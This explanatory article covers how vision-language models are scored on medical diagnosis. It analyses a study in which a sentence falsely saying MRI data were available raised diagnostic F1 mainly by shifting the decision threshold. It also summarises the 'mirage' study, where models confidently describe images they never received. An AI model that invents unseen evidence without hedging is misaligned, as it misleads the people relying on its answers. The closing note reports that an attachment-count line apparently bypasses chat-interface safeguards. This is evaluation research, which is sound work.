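# How telling a multimodal model that a medical image is present can raise its diagnostic score without any image being processed

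## How vision-language models receive a scan, and how their diagnoses are scored

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes text and images as input and answers in text. Researchers test such models as diagnostic aids by giving them a patient's record, with or without a scan, and asking for a diagnosis. Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, found that several of these models scored far better on the same patient records when the prompt said that MRI data were available, even though the models received none.

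To help explain how that can happen, this section describes what a vision-language model receives when someone attaches a scan and how evaluators combine a few hundred diagnoses into a single score.

### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and runs every later computation on those lists. It can therefore also take in an image if another component first converts the image into lists of the same length.

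The usual design, which *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) sets out, has a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small square patches, 16 by 16 pixels for instance, and turns each patch into a vector (again, a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector in the light of the others, so that according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) the vectors carry both local detail and the overall structure of the picture. The connector, a much smaller network, converts the vectors to the length of a word embedding. The results are image tokens, and the software puts them in one row with the text tokens:

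(v1, v2, …, vm, t1, t2, …, tn)

Here the v's are the m image tokens and the t's are the n text tokens. The language model produces its answer from the whole row.

Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the sizes for a family of Alibaba models that Vu and Balloccu tested. The software resizes a picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The connector then merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and 256 image tokens. In the version with 3 billion parameters, each image token is a list of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the list for a word. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that an image token then sits in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

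An MRI scan is a three-dimensional volume, so it must first be converted into a form the model can take. The volumes in Vu and Balloccu's data typically measure 256 by 256 by about 200 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels). The researchers drew three slices through each volume, one along each axis, and sent the drawing as an ordinary picture. They also measured the volumes of the regions of the cerebral cortex and wrote these out in sentences. Their models therefore received the scan partly as image tokens and partly as plain text.

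### What the model receives when nobody attaches a scan

A chat template is a short piece of code that turns a user's message into the row of tokens the model receives. Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates*, a documentation page for the software library that Vu and Balloccu used, reproduces one. The code goes through the items in a message, inserting a placeholder where each image belongs and copying any text. It has no instruction for an image that the text mentions but the user never attached.

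In an example conversation about holiday pictures on Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-VL* page, the template adds placeholders to the turns where the user supplies images, but not to a later turn where the user only asks about details in those images. According to the same page, the software returns pixel values only if it has received an image.

When a scan is missing, the model receives only text tokens, with no blank picture or error message in place of the scan. If the text says that an MRI is available, that sentence is the only trace of an MRI in the input. The model could in principle detect the absence, since an input with a picture contains image tokens and this one contains none. It could then point out that no scan has arrived, but nothing in the template forces it to.

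### Four things a prompt can do about an image

A prompt can take four different stances on whether there is an image:

- It can assert that the image is there: "Number of image attachments: 1. What is your diagnosis from this brain MRI?"
- It can imply the image by asking about it: "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"
- It can say nothing about images: "You are given patient clinical information. Does this patient have major depression?"
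- It can admit that the image is missing: "The chest X-ray has been removed for this question. Take your best guess."

The "assert", "imply" and "admit" examples follow the wording in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of how models answer questions about images they were not given. The "silent" example follows Vu and Balloccu's text-only prompt.

An availability preamble is a statement in the prompt, true or false, that an image or scan is present. In the MRI study, the text-only prompt mentions just the patient's clinical information, and the other version adds the preamble "and their MRI data (brain parcellation volume, visualization of brain regions)". Parcellation is the division of the brain into named regions. The rest of the instruction is identical, including the answer format. A guess prompt tells the model that the image is missing and asks for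 its best guess.

Real prompts often mix these. For VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, Asadi and colleagues used an instruction telling the model that it has a radiology image in front of it, and the questions are usually worded as if an image were there too. If an experimenter removes the images but keeps these instructions, the model is falsely told that an image is present. Rewriting the instructions to acknowledge the missing image turns the prompt into a guess prompt. Either result could be described as "the score without images", though the models have received quite different text.

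### Counting right and wrong diagnoses

In the MRI study, each model had to return one of two categories, such as "Major Depressive Disorder" or "Control", and a short explanation. The researchers scored only the category, by comparing it with the diagnosis on file. Illness counts as the positive answer, so a true positive (TP) is an ill person the model labels ill, and a false positive (FP) is a healthy person it labels ill. A false negative (FN) is an ill person it labels healthy, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person it labels healthy.

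The common scores are fractions built from these counts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, define them as follows:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of "ill" answers that are correct. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of ill people the model identifies as ill. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls closer to the smaller one.

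Take an invented test with 100 people, 40 of them ill, and a cautious model that rarely answers "ill":

| | Model answers "ill" | Model answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ill people | 10 (TP) | 30 (FN) |
| 60 healthy people | 2 (FP) | 58 (TN) |

Precision is 10/12, or 0.83. Recall is 10/40, or 0.25. Accuracy is 68/100, or 0.68, and F1 is 20/(20 + 2 + 30), or 0.38. F1 is well below the ordinary average of precision and recall, 0.54, because the low recall reduces F1 more than it reduces the average.

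F1 can be a better measure than accuracy when an illness is rare. If 5 people in 100 are ill, a model that labels everybody healthy is 95% accurate but useless. Its F1 is zero because it has no true positives.

However, the F1 formula leaves out true negatives. If the cautious model correctly labels another 900 healthy people, its accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.97, but its F1 stays at 0.38.

Now replace the cautious model with one that answers "ill" every time, whatever the record contains. Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of people who are ill, and n the number of people. Then TP = pn, FP = (1 − p)n and FN = 0, so

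F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p)

With 40 ill people in 100, p is 0.4, and a model that always answers "ill" has an F1 of 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. The cautious model has an F1 of only 0.38, although its "ill" answers were right five times in six. Its accuracy is higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.40 for the always-ill model. The always-ill model's F1 also depends heavily on the share of people in the sample who are ill, rising from 0.18 when a tenth are ill to 0.67 when half are and 0.95 when nine tenths are.

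Lipton and colleagues prove a more general result about a classifier that has no information about individual people and labels c of them ill at random. If the number of people who are really ill is a, and they make up a fraction p of the total, the classifier's expected F1 is 2cp/(a + c), which rises as c increases. In the invented test, labelling 10 random people ill gives an expected F1 of 0.16, labelling 40 gives 0.40, and labelling all 100 gives 0.57. An uninformed classifier therefore gets its highest expected F1 by labelling everyone ill, however rare the illness.

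The choice of baseline therefore matters. Vu and Balloccu compare their models with a random classifier that answers "ill" as often as the illness occurs in the sample. Its expected F1 equals that proportion, p, which is 0.40 for their depression data (701 patients among 1,772 people) and 0.36 for their data on cognitive decline (487 among 1,336). Always answering "ill" would score 0.57 and 0.53 on the same people. This seems the more useful baseline for judging diagnostic skill, and a model can beat the random classifier while still scoring below it.

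Statisticians who work on medical prediction tend to be wary of F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements. First, a measure should, on average, take its best value when the predicted probabilities are correct. Second, it should either measure only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of wrong decisions. F1 was the only measure that met neither requirement.

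Their worked example, a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant, shows how much F1 depends on which answer counts as positive. At the recommended cut-off, the model produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives, for an F1 of 0.82. If "benign" counts as positive instead, the same predictions give 0.76. Averaging the two values, which is called macro-F1, removes this asymmetry, but *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that both values still depend on prevalence.

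A high F1 doesn't guarantee clinical usefulness either. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, considered cancer testing, where a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Most people would want the test that misses the fewest cancers, but F1 was highest for a test that was better at correctly identifying healthy people.

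### Multimodal gain and the usual inference from it

The multimodal gain is the score with text and image minus the score with text only. If a model reaches an F1 of 0.45 from patients' records alone and 0.60 from the records and scans together, the gain is 0.15. The usual inference from a positive gain is that the model read the image, because the score rose when the experimenter added it.

Asadi and colleagues observe that researchers have commonly taken high accuracy on image benchmarks as a sign of visual understanding, even though a model may be able to answer many of the questions from the text alone. They recommend reporting the difference between performance with and without the image, which is more careful than looking only at the final score. If the text stays the same, a model that relies entirely on it should gain nothing from the images.

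The inference can go wrong at that last condition, because an experimenter who adds a scan to a record will naturally edit the prompt to mention it. Compared with the text-only version, the fullest version of Vu and Balloccu's input adds the availability preamble, the written volumes of the brain regions and the picture of the brain. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the effect of the image with the effects of the added text.

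Asadi and colleagues removed the images from their benchmark without changing the prompts, so the difference between their scores with and without images excludes the effect of the wording alone. The two procedures can give different gains for the same model on the same cases because they use different prompts when there is no image.

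## Why one sentence can raise a diagnostic score without adding evidence

In the MRI study, every participant's prompt contained the same availability preamble, so it gave no information about which participants were ill and could only change how the model used the rest of the record. It might help the model distinguish ill participants from healthy ones, or it might make the model more likely to answer "ill" on the same evidence. Either change would raise F1 if the model had been answering "ill" too rarely.

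We can work out which of these happened from the published results. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter model, tested on depression data from the German research cohort FOR2107. Without receiving any scan, the model's F1 rose from 0.153 with the text-only prompt to 0.728 with the preamble.

### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory treats a diagnosis as a comparison between the amount of evidence for illness that the model finds in a record and a decision threshold, which is the amount it needs before it answers "ill". Ill people tend to have more evidence of illness in their records than healthy people, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the groups are, and moving the threshold does not change it.

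The standard measures, which *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* sets out for an experiment on human perception, are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy people the model labels ill. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The index d′ is the distance between the groups in standard deviations, and a model that can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is positive when the model is biased towards "healthy" and negative when it is biased towards "ill".

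In an invented sample of 100 people, 40 of them ill, a model has a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Its d′ is about 2, its c is about 1 and its F1 is 0.65. If the threshold drops by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the hit rate rises to 0.84 and the false-alarm rate to 0.16. F1 rises to 0.81, even though d′ is still about 2 and the model has no new information about anyone.

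### The counts behind the F1 scores

Vu and Balloccu tested twelve models on both sets of patient records under five conditions. In the text-only condition, a model received just the record, and in the preamble-only condition it also received the preamble. The preamble-plus-image condition added the picture of the patient's brain, and the full input added both the picture and the written brain volumes. In the swapped-image condition, the researchers kept the written volumes but replaced the picture with a photograph of a dog or a stylised brain.

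They publish precision, recall and accuracy for each model, but not the underlying counts, d′ or c. The counts can be derived from the published figures to within a few people, because those figures are rounded. With the preamble, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a recall of 0.623, which is 437 of the 701 patients, and a precision of 0.876, which implies 62 false positives. The d′ and c values below are calculated from counts derived this way.

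| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FOR2107 | True positives (of 701) | False positives (of 1,071) | F1 | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 58 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.637 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Preamble-only | 437 | 62 | 0.728 | 0.816 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Preamble plus image | 389 | 54 | 0.680 | 0.794 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Full input | 592 | 345 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Swapped image | 563 | 282 | 0.728 | 0.763 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

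With the text-only prompt, the model labelled only 58 people ill, all of them correctly. Adding the preamble produced 379 more true positives and 62 false positives. By this calculation, the preamble lowered the threshold for labelling someone ill by about 1.7 standard deviations but did not change discrimination.

F1 is almost the same with the full input (0.723) as with the preamble alone (0.728), but the model answers "ill" much more often. It correctly identifies 155 more patients but wrongly labels 283 more healthy people as ill, and accuracy falls from 0.816 to 0.744. Someone who looked only at F1 would conclude that the scan made no difference. Replacing the scan with a dog photograph or a stylised brain gives nearly the same result. The full-input and swapped-image conditions both include the written brain volumes, while the preamble-plus-image condition doesn't, so the written volumes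 probably account for most of the extra false positives.

The text-only row needs a correction because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, described in *Search efforts and face recognition*, adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms and 1 to each total. This makes the false-alarm rate 0.5/1,072 and d′ 1.9. But zero false positives among 1,071 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.3%, which would give a d′ of about 1.4, and with much lower rates, which would give a higher d′. The text-only value is therefore only a rough estimate, and its match with the preamble-only value is partly luck.

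The same model's results on OASIS-3, the American cohort with the cognitive-decline data, don't have this problem. The text-only prompt produced about 74 true positives and 3 false positives, and adding the preamble raised these to about 212 and 21. d′ rises from 1.6 to 1.8, and c falls from 1.8 to 1.1. The preamble again mostly changed the threshold, though it perhaps improved discrimination slightly.

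Lowering the threshold increases both true positives and false positives, and raising it reduces both. If the preamble mainly changes the threshold, the two counts should therefore move together. They did in all 24 combinations of twelve models and two datasets. Adding the preamble raised both counts in 20 combinations and lowered both in the other four.

The framing effect is the change in a model's answers that the preamble causes on its own. It lowered some models' scores, partly because a lower threshold helps only if the threshold was too high to begin with. InternVL3.5-14B already did well on OASIS-3 with text alone, with about 340 true positives and 53 false positives. The preamble raised these to 464 and 638, and F1 fell from 0.773 to 0.584. On FOR2107, the preamble instead led Qwen3-VL-2B to make fewer positive diagnoses. True positives fell from 279 to 115 and false positives from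 42 to 4. Its F1 fell from 0.546 to 0.281, although its d′ hardly changed (1.5 and 1.7).

### The equal-variance assumption

The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies as much among ill people as among healthy people. That may well be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on 168,000 trials in which they had to tell facts from falsehoods, and found unequal variances in all three.

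Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) as the threshold changes tests whether the variances are equal. If they are, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. For the instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.63. When the slope is below 1, d′ falls as the threshold drops, even if the model's underlying ability to separate the groups is constant.

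For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on FOR2107, the line from the preamble-only result to the full-input result has a slope of 0.63. The drop in d′ from 1.9 to 1.5 could therefore be a side effect of the formula, with the full input moving only the threshold. The text-only result fits the same line, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 at that point. A model with that rate would almost certainly make no false positives among 1,071 people. All three results are compatible with a model whose discrimination never changed, although three points, one of them very uncertain, can't establish the shape of the curve.

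### The signal in the text record

A change of threshold can only raise F1 this much if the record already contains enough information to separate patients from controls. The FOR2107 records do, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached an accuracy of 0.868 from them without any mention of MRI. Vu and Balloccu removed obvious giveaways such as suicidal thoughts, but the records still include questionnaires on stress, resilience, social support, life events and drinking.

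The paper's list of FOR2107 variables includes one that should be checked, called "Group" and described as "Patient grouping or diagnosis". It may only be the label that the researchers used for scoring. But if the models received it, the record contained the answer, and the preamble may have changed how often a small model used it. The model would still be using the text and not the scan, but it would be repeating a recorded diagnosis, which is much less interesting than inferring one from the other variables.

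The prompt asks for the category first and the explanation second, so a model that answers directly gives its diagnosis before it writes any reasoning. The preamble therefore can't have raised such a model's score by prompting a more careful written analysis of the record.

### Where a threshold shift is not enough

Ministral-3-3B, a small model from Mistral, gained even more F1 than Qwen2.5-VL-3B between the text-only prompt and the full input, and a threshold shift explains only part of that gain.

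| Ministral-3-3B, FOR2107 | True positives (of 701) | False positives (of 1,071) | F1 | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 23 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.617 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Preamble-only | 252 | 98 | 0.480 | 0.691 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Preamble plus image | 440 | 77 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Full input | 380 | 41 | 0.677 | 0.796 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Swapped image | 426 | 135 | 0.675 | 0.769 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

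The change from text-only to preamble-only could be a threshold shift, because the text-only row gives only an imprecise estimate of d′. When the researchers then added the brain image, true positives rose from 252 to 440 and false positives fell from 98 to 77, which a threshold shift alone can't explain. If the model had still ranked people in the same order, changing the threshold could not have raised one count and lowered the other. This holds without assuming normal curves or equal variances.

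Replacing the real scan with an unrelated picture left F1 almost unchanged, at 0.675 compared with 0.677, but false positives rose from about 41 to 135. The similar F1 scores are therefore not strong evidence that the content of the image is irrelevant. The two results could reflect the same discrimination at different thresholds only if the slope of the line between them were typical of a language model, but it is 0.27, about half the lowest slope that Cacioli reports.

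Ministral-3-3B seems to respond to what is in the picture, but this doesn't show that it can read a diagnosis from it. Vu and Balloccu note that the best published machine-learning result on this cohort is 62% accuracy, after a search over four million models that also had genetic and other data. A general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to have found much diagnostic information in three slices. Instead, an unrelated picture may disrupt the model's reading of the record, while a brain scan may not, whichever patient it came from. Pairing each patient's record with somebody else's scan would help to settle this.

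On OASIS-3, the preamble raised the same model's F1 from 0.504 to 0.541 but lowered its accuracy from 0.716 to 0.540, because it added about 170 true positives and 405 false positives. Under the equal-variance formula, d′ falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although with a slope of 0.63 a threshold shift alone could again explain the change. In either case, the model's F1 with the preamble is only slightly higher than the 0.53 it would score by labelling everybody ill.

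The choice of baseline also affects the depression results. In the latest version of their paper, Vu and Balloccu give 0.52 as the F1 of a random classifier on FOR2107, but their formula averages the F1 for patients with the F1 for controls, while the models' scores are for patients only. Calculated for patients only, the random classifier's F1 is 0.40, and always answering "depressed" gives 0.57. Ministral-3-3B with the preamble alone falls between them at 0.480. However, its accuracy of 0.691 is well above the 0.396 from always diagnosing depression, and also above the 0.604 from never diagnosing it. The model therefore has some real ability to distinguish patients from controls, which is hard to see by comparing its F1 with a single baseline.

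### Calibration and the probability of depression

The final answer shows only which side of the threshold a person fell on, so Vu and Balloccu also looked at the probabilities behind it. The two possible answers begin with different tokens, "Major" and "Control", so they took the model's probability for each as the first token of the answer and rescaled the two to add up to 1.

They then measured calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match what actually happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of depression, about 70 of them are depressed. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the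 predicted probability of depression and y is 1 for a patient and 0 for a control. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| FOR2107 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B ECE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B Brier | Ministral-3-3B ECE | Ministral-3-3B Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| Preamble-only | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.199 | 0.219 |
| Full input | 0.155 | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Both scores improve sharply as soon as the preamble is added. A model that gave everybody in this cohort a zero probability of depression would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.396, and both text-only results are close to that. A model that gave everybody the same 39.6% probability would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.239. A model can therefore eliminate its calibration error by raising its average probability to match the prevalence, even if it cannot tell any two people apart. This makes a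 lower ECE alone weak evidence of better diagnosis. Cacioli makes the same general criticism of ECE, that it mixes discrimination with bias.

The Brier scores are more informative. Both models score below 0.239 with the preamble, though Ministral-3-3B is only 0.02 below that value, so they must be using information about individual people. Since neither model received a scan, that information must come from the text record.

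The average predicted probability of depression also rose for both patients and controls. If the model had only become better at telling the two groups apart, the probability would have risen for patients and fallen for controls. Vu and Balloccu therefore say that better discrimination can't be the only cause, and that the calibration gain can coexist with a bias towards one label.

The preamble's share of the total change depends on the measure. In the first version of the paper, the researchers attributed about 72% of the confidence shift to the preamble. In the revision, they compared calibration instead, and the preamble accounted for 96% of the ECE improvement between text-only and full input for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 91% for Ministral-3-3B. These figures can differ because the confidence shift counts every increase in the probability of depression, including increases for healthy people.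 Calibration improves only while the increases bring the probabilities closer to the truth, so it can level off while confidence keeps rising.

In the reconstructed counts for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the number of people the model labelled ill rose from 58 to 499 with the preamble and to 937 with the full input, so the preamble produced half of the increase. It produced all of the gain in F1 and more than all of the gain in accuracy, because the rest of the input lowered accuracy. A claim that "most of the gain comes from the preamble" therefore needs to specify the measure.

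### Which words have the effect

To find out which features of the preamble matter, Vu and Balloccu replaced it with 27 other phrases and gave the resulting prompts to Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 15 patients with depression. Some phrases mentioned brain scans or clinical results. Others cast the model as an expert, gave formatting instructions or had nothing to do with medicine.

The researchers measured how much each phrase changed the model's probability of depression compared with the text-only prompt. They also examined the hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer of a language model updates as it processes a token. They averaged the difference between the hidden states with and without the MRI preamble to find the direction in which the preamble tends to shift the hidden state. They then calculated how closely the shift from each new phrase matched that direction, on a scale from 1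 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

| Phrase | Alignment with the MRI preamble | Change in probability of depression |
|---|---|---|
| "Brain MRI findings are available." | +0.43 | +0.02 |
| "Diagnostic results are available." | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| "Brain scans have been performed." | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| "A clinical diagnosis has been established." | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| "You are an expert clinical psychiatrist." | −0.49 | −0.07 |
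| "The patient has been assessed for a psychiatric disorder." | −0.49 | −0.11 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | −0.53 | −0.08 |

Vu and Balloccu conclude that announcing that a result is available triggers the effect, most strongly when the result is an MRI. The ordering of the phrases fits this, but the largest increase among the 19 phrases whose scores the paper lists is only 2 percentage points. The original preamble raised the share of patients the model identified from 8% to 62%. A sentence announcing MRI findings thus reproduced almost none of that increase, and with 15 patients a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The decreases are larger and may be more interesting.

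The researchers chose where in the model to measure the direction using a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at each earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. They found the first layer where the preamble noticeably raised the probability of depression and took the hidden states from the layer just before it. This method shows where the preamble's influence becomes visible but not what caused it.

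The paper also gives a formula for how a phrase's alignment should translate into probability:

P(depression) = σ(b + a × alignment)

Here b is the log odds of depression from the record alone, a is the model's sensitivity to the preamble, and σ converts log odds back into a probability. Adding the same amount to every patient's log odds is equivalent to shifting the threshold, because it leaves the order of the patients unchanged. But the formula comes from an approximation that assumes each phrase shifts all patients' log odds equally, so it isn't independent evidence that the preamble works that way.

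Vu and Balloccu describe all of this as correlational. They measured the direction in one model at one layer, and did not add it to the hidden state or remove it to see whether the diagnosis changed. The printed formula for the direction also probably has its terms reversed by mistake. It subtracts the preamble's hidden states from the text-only ones, which would make the direction point away from the preamble, but the discussion treats positive alignment as a resemblance to the preamble.

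### Priming, association or sensitivity to wording

Vu and Balloccu relate the effect to priming, the finding in psychology that exposure to one thing influences how people respond to the next. *Mistaking imagination for reality* reports a close human parallel, in which imagining a stimulus made people readier to report that they had seen it. In signal-detection terms, they lowered their threshold. But priming explains little about what the models do. It doesn't explain why a mention of MRI should favour depression, and it is hard to reconcile with the results of the phrase probe. If related words were enough, saying that the patient had been assessed for a psychiatric disorder should have raised the probability of depression, but that phrase lowered the probability more than any other in the list.

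Models may also have learned to associate scans with illness. Doctors usually order a brain scan because they suspect a problem, so in medical writing a patient with an MRI is more likely to be ill than a patient without one. A model that had learned this would treat the preamble as a hint that illness is common among these patients. The hint would be misleading in FOR2107, because that research project scanned healthy volunteers too.

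Hints about how common something is tend to shift the threshold. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on people checking photo IDs, varied how often the photo failed to match. This changed the participants' threshold but had no detectable effect on d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that stating a base rate in the prompt also acted mainly on the threshold when language models judged texts, and that the size of the shift depended on the wording. Base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, shifted by only 6% to 51% of the study's benchmark. The further-trained versions of two of them, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, shifted by more than the benchmark. The models in the MRI study have also had further training, so a large response to a weak hint wouldn't be surprising.

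The association account would explain why the preamble made models more likely to answer "ill" in 20 of 24 cases. It also fits the study's test of a false claim that functional MRI, which records brain activity, was available. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored an F1 of 0.702 on FOR2107 with this claim, compared with 0.056 with a sentence about the weather. But nobody has tested the account directly, such as by checking whether models respond more strongly to scans that doctors order only when they suspect serious illness. The account also has to explain why "Brain MRI findings are available" had so little effect.

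That last result looks more like general prompt sensitivity, the tendency of language models to answer the same request differently when its wording changes slightly. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked genes from identical data under two prompts with nearly the same meaning and produced noticeably different lists. Each prompt gave stable results when repeated, so rerunning it would not have exposed the problem. The MRI study's results are also repeatable, because the researchers switched off random sampling, but another wording might still give a different diagnosis.

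Sensitivity to wording can't be the whole explanation either, since it doesn't explain why most of the shifts go in one direction. The changes that Vu and Balloccu cite from earlier work are also smaller, at up to 0.25 in F1 for language models on clinical tasks, compared with 0.575 here. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that labels almost nobody ill has an F1 near zero and a lot of room to rise. The most plausible explanation is probably that some learned link between medical results and illness sets the usual direction of the shifts, while a strong dependence on exact wording sets their size.

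A lower threshold may mean that a model needs less evidence to diagnose depression, or that it has become more inclined to write "Major" than "Control", whatever the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models endorse taking an action, separates these possibilities by reversing the question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. For seven of the 16 models, the criterion kept the same sign under all three reversed wordings, as it should if the threshold concerns the evidence. For four, it flipped under all three, which suggests a bias toward one of the answer words. Rewording the question without reversing it changed little, so ordinary paraphrases would not have revealed the difference. Renaming the two categories would be an easy way to run the same test on the MRI prompts.

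### Checks that remove a threshold effect

If the preamble only moves the threshold, an evaluator can cancel its effect. The simplest method is to tune the threshold separately for each version of the prompt. The evaluator sets aside some patients and controls, obtains the model's probability of depression for each, finds the cut-off that gives the best F1, and applies it to everybody else. A pure threshold effect should then disappear, and any difference that remains reflects discrimination.

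If Qwen2.5-VL-3B's text-only discrimination (d′) on FOR2107 is really 1.9, tuning should raise its text-only F1 from 0.153 to about 0.80, which is higher than it reached with any of the study's other inputs. At the lower d′ estimate of 1.4, F1 should rise to about 0.71. These predictions are rough because they extrapolate a long way from a single extreme result, and unequal variances would change them. They could be tested using only the label probabilities that Vu and Balloccu extracted.

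The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a related check that doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so adding the same amount to everyone's log odds doesn't change it.

Contextual calibration is an older method that needs no labelled patients. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) after finding that language models of the time favoured certain answers because of the prompt's wording and examples. The evaluator first runs the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the real text. The resulting probabilities must reflect the prompt, since the input contains no case. The evaluator then divides the model's probabilities for each real case by these baseline probabilities and rescales the results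 to add up to 1.

Suppose a blank record gets a 5% probability of depression with the text-only prompt and 30% with the preamble, and a patient gets 15% with the text-only prompt. If the preamble shifts all log odds by the same amount, the patient gets 59% with it. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the diagnosis changes from healthy to depressed. Contextual calibration removes this framing effect, and the patient gets 77% with either prompt.

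The correction works this well only if the preamble affects a blank record and a real one by the same amount, which is far from certain. A record of "N/A" is odd alongside an announcement of MRI data, and a model may treat it as odd. Contextual calibration also sets the blank record to 50%, which may not be the best threshold for a sample in which 40% of people are depressed. Threshold tuning is more reliable when labelled cases are available, as they are in any benchmark. Neither method would remove the effect of the brain picture on Ministral-3-3B, because the picture changed the order in which the model ranked people.

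## Saying an image is there, leaving it implied, or admitting it is missing

In the MRI study, every prompt contained a full patient record, and the question made sense without a scan. But many benchmark questions about medical images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", imply that there is an image even when none is attached.

A question about a picture mentions the picture unless somebody rewrites it, so experimenters rarely have an equivalent of the MRI study's text-only prompt. Instead, they compare leaving the image implied with admitting that it is missing. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues tried both on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, without supplying an image either time. The model answered fewer questions correctly when told that the image was missing.

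They suggest that the model works in two different ways depending on whether the prompt implies an image. More ordinary explanations are also possible, and experiments on other models show how large their effects can be.

### Mirages and hallucinations

Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if the model describes an image it never received and doesn't hedge, ask for the image or say that it is assuming one. When they asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to estimate the size of a crowd but attached no photograph, it replied that there were ninety-eight people in the image.

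They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model invents details within a situation it otherwise has right, such as a made-up citation in an essay or an extra object in its description of a photograph it did receive. In a mirage, the model has no photograph, so it is wrong about the whole situation.

The final answer in a mirage can still be correct. If a model replies "no" when asked whether a missing X-ray shows a collapsed lung, it will often be right, because most lungs aren't collapsed. A benchmark that checks only the final answer will count that reply as a success.

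### How often models describe a missing image

To measure how common mirages are, the Stanford researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions with no images, ten in each of 20 categories. The categories range from chest X-rays and tissue slides to birds, licence plates and floor plans. They sent each question on its own, adding "Answer based on the image" only if the question could pass for general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon.

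GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. Across the tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rate averaged more than 60%.

They then added an instruction, of a kind evaluators often use, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence in the data. The mirage rate rose in every model but one, and for most models it reached 90% to 100%. The instruction implies that visual evidence exists, and this seems to have influenced the models more than the request to rely on evidence, which could have prompted them to point out that there was none.

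A line stating the number of attachments as 1 also raised the rates sharply. It did so even in the companies' own chat interfaces, where models otherwise mention a missing image more often than through the API. The researchers suspect that these interfaces have safeguards and that the line bypasses them.

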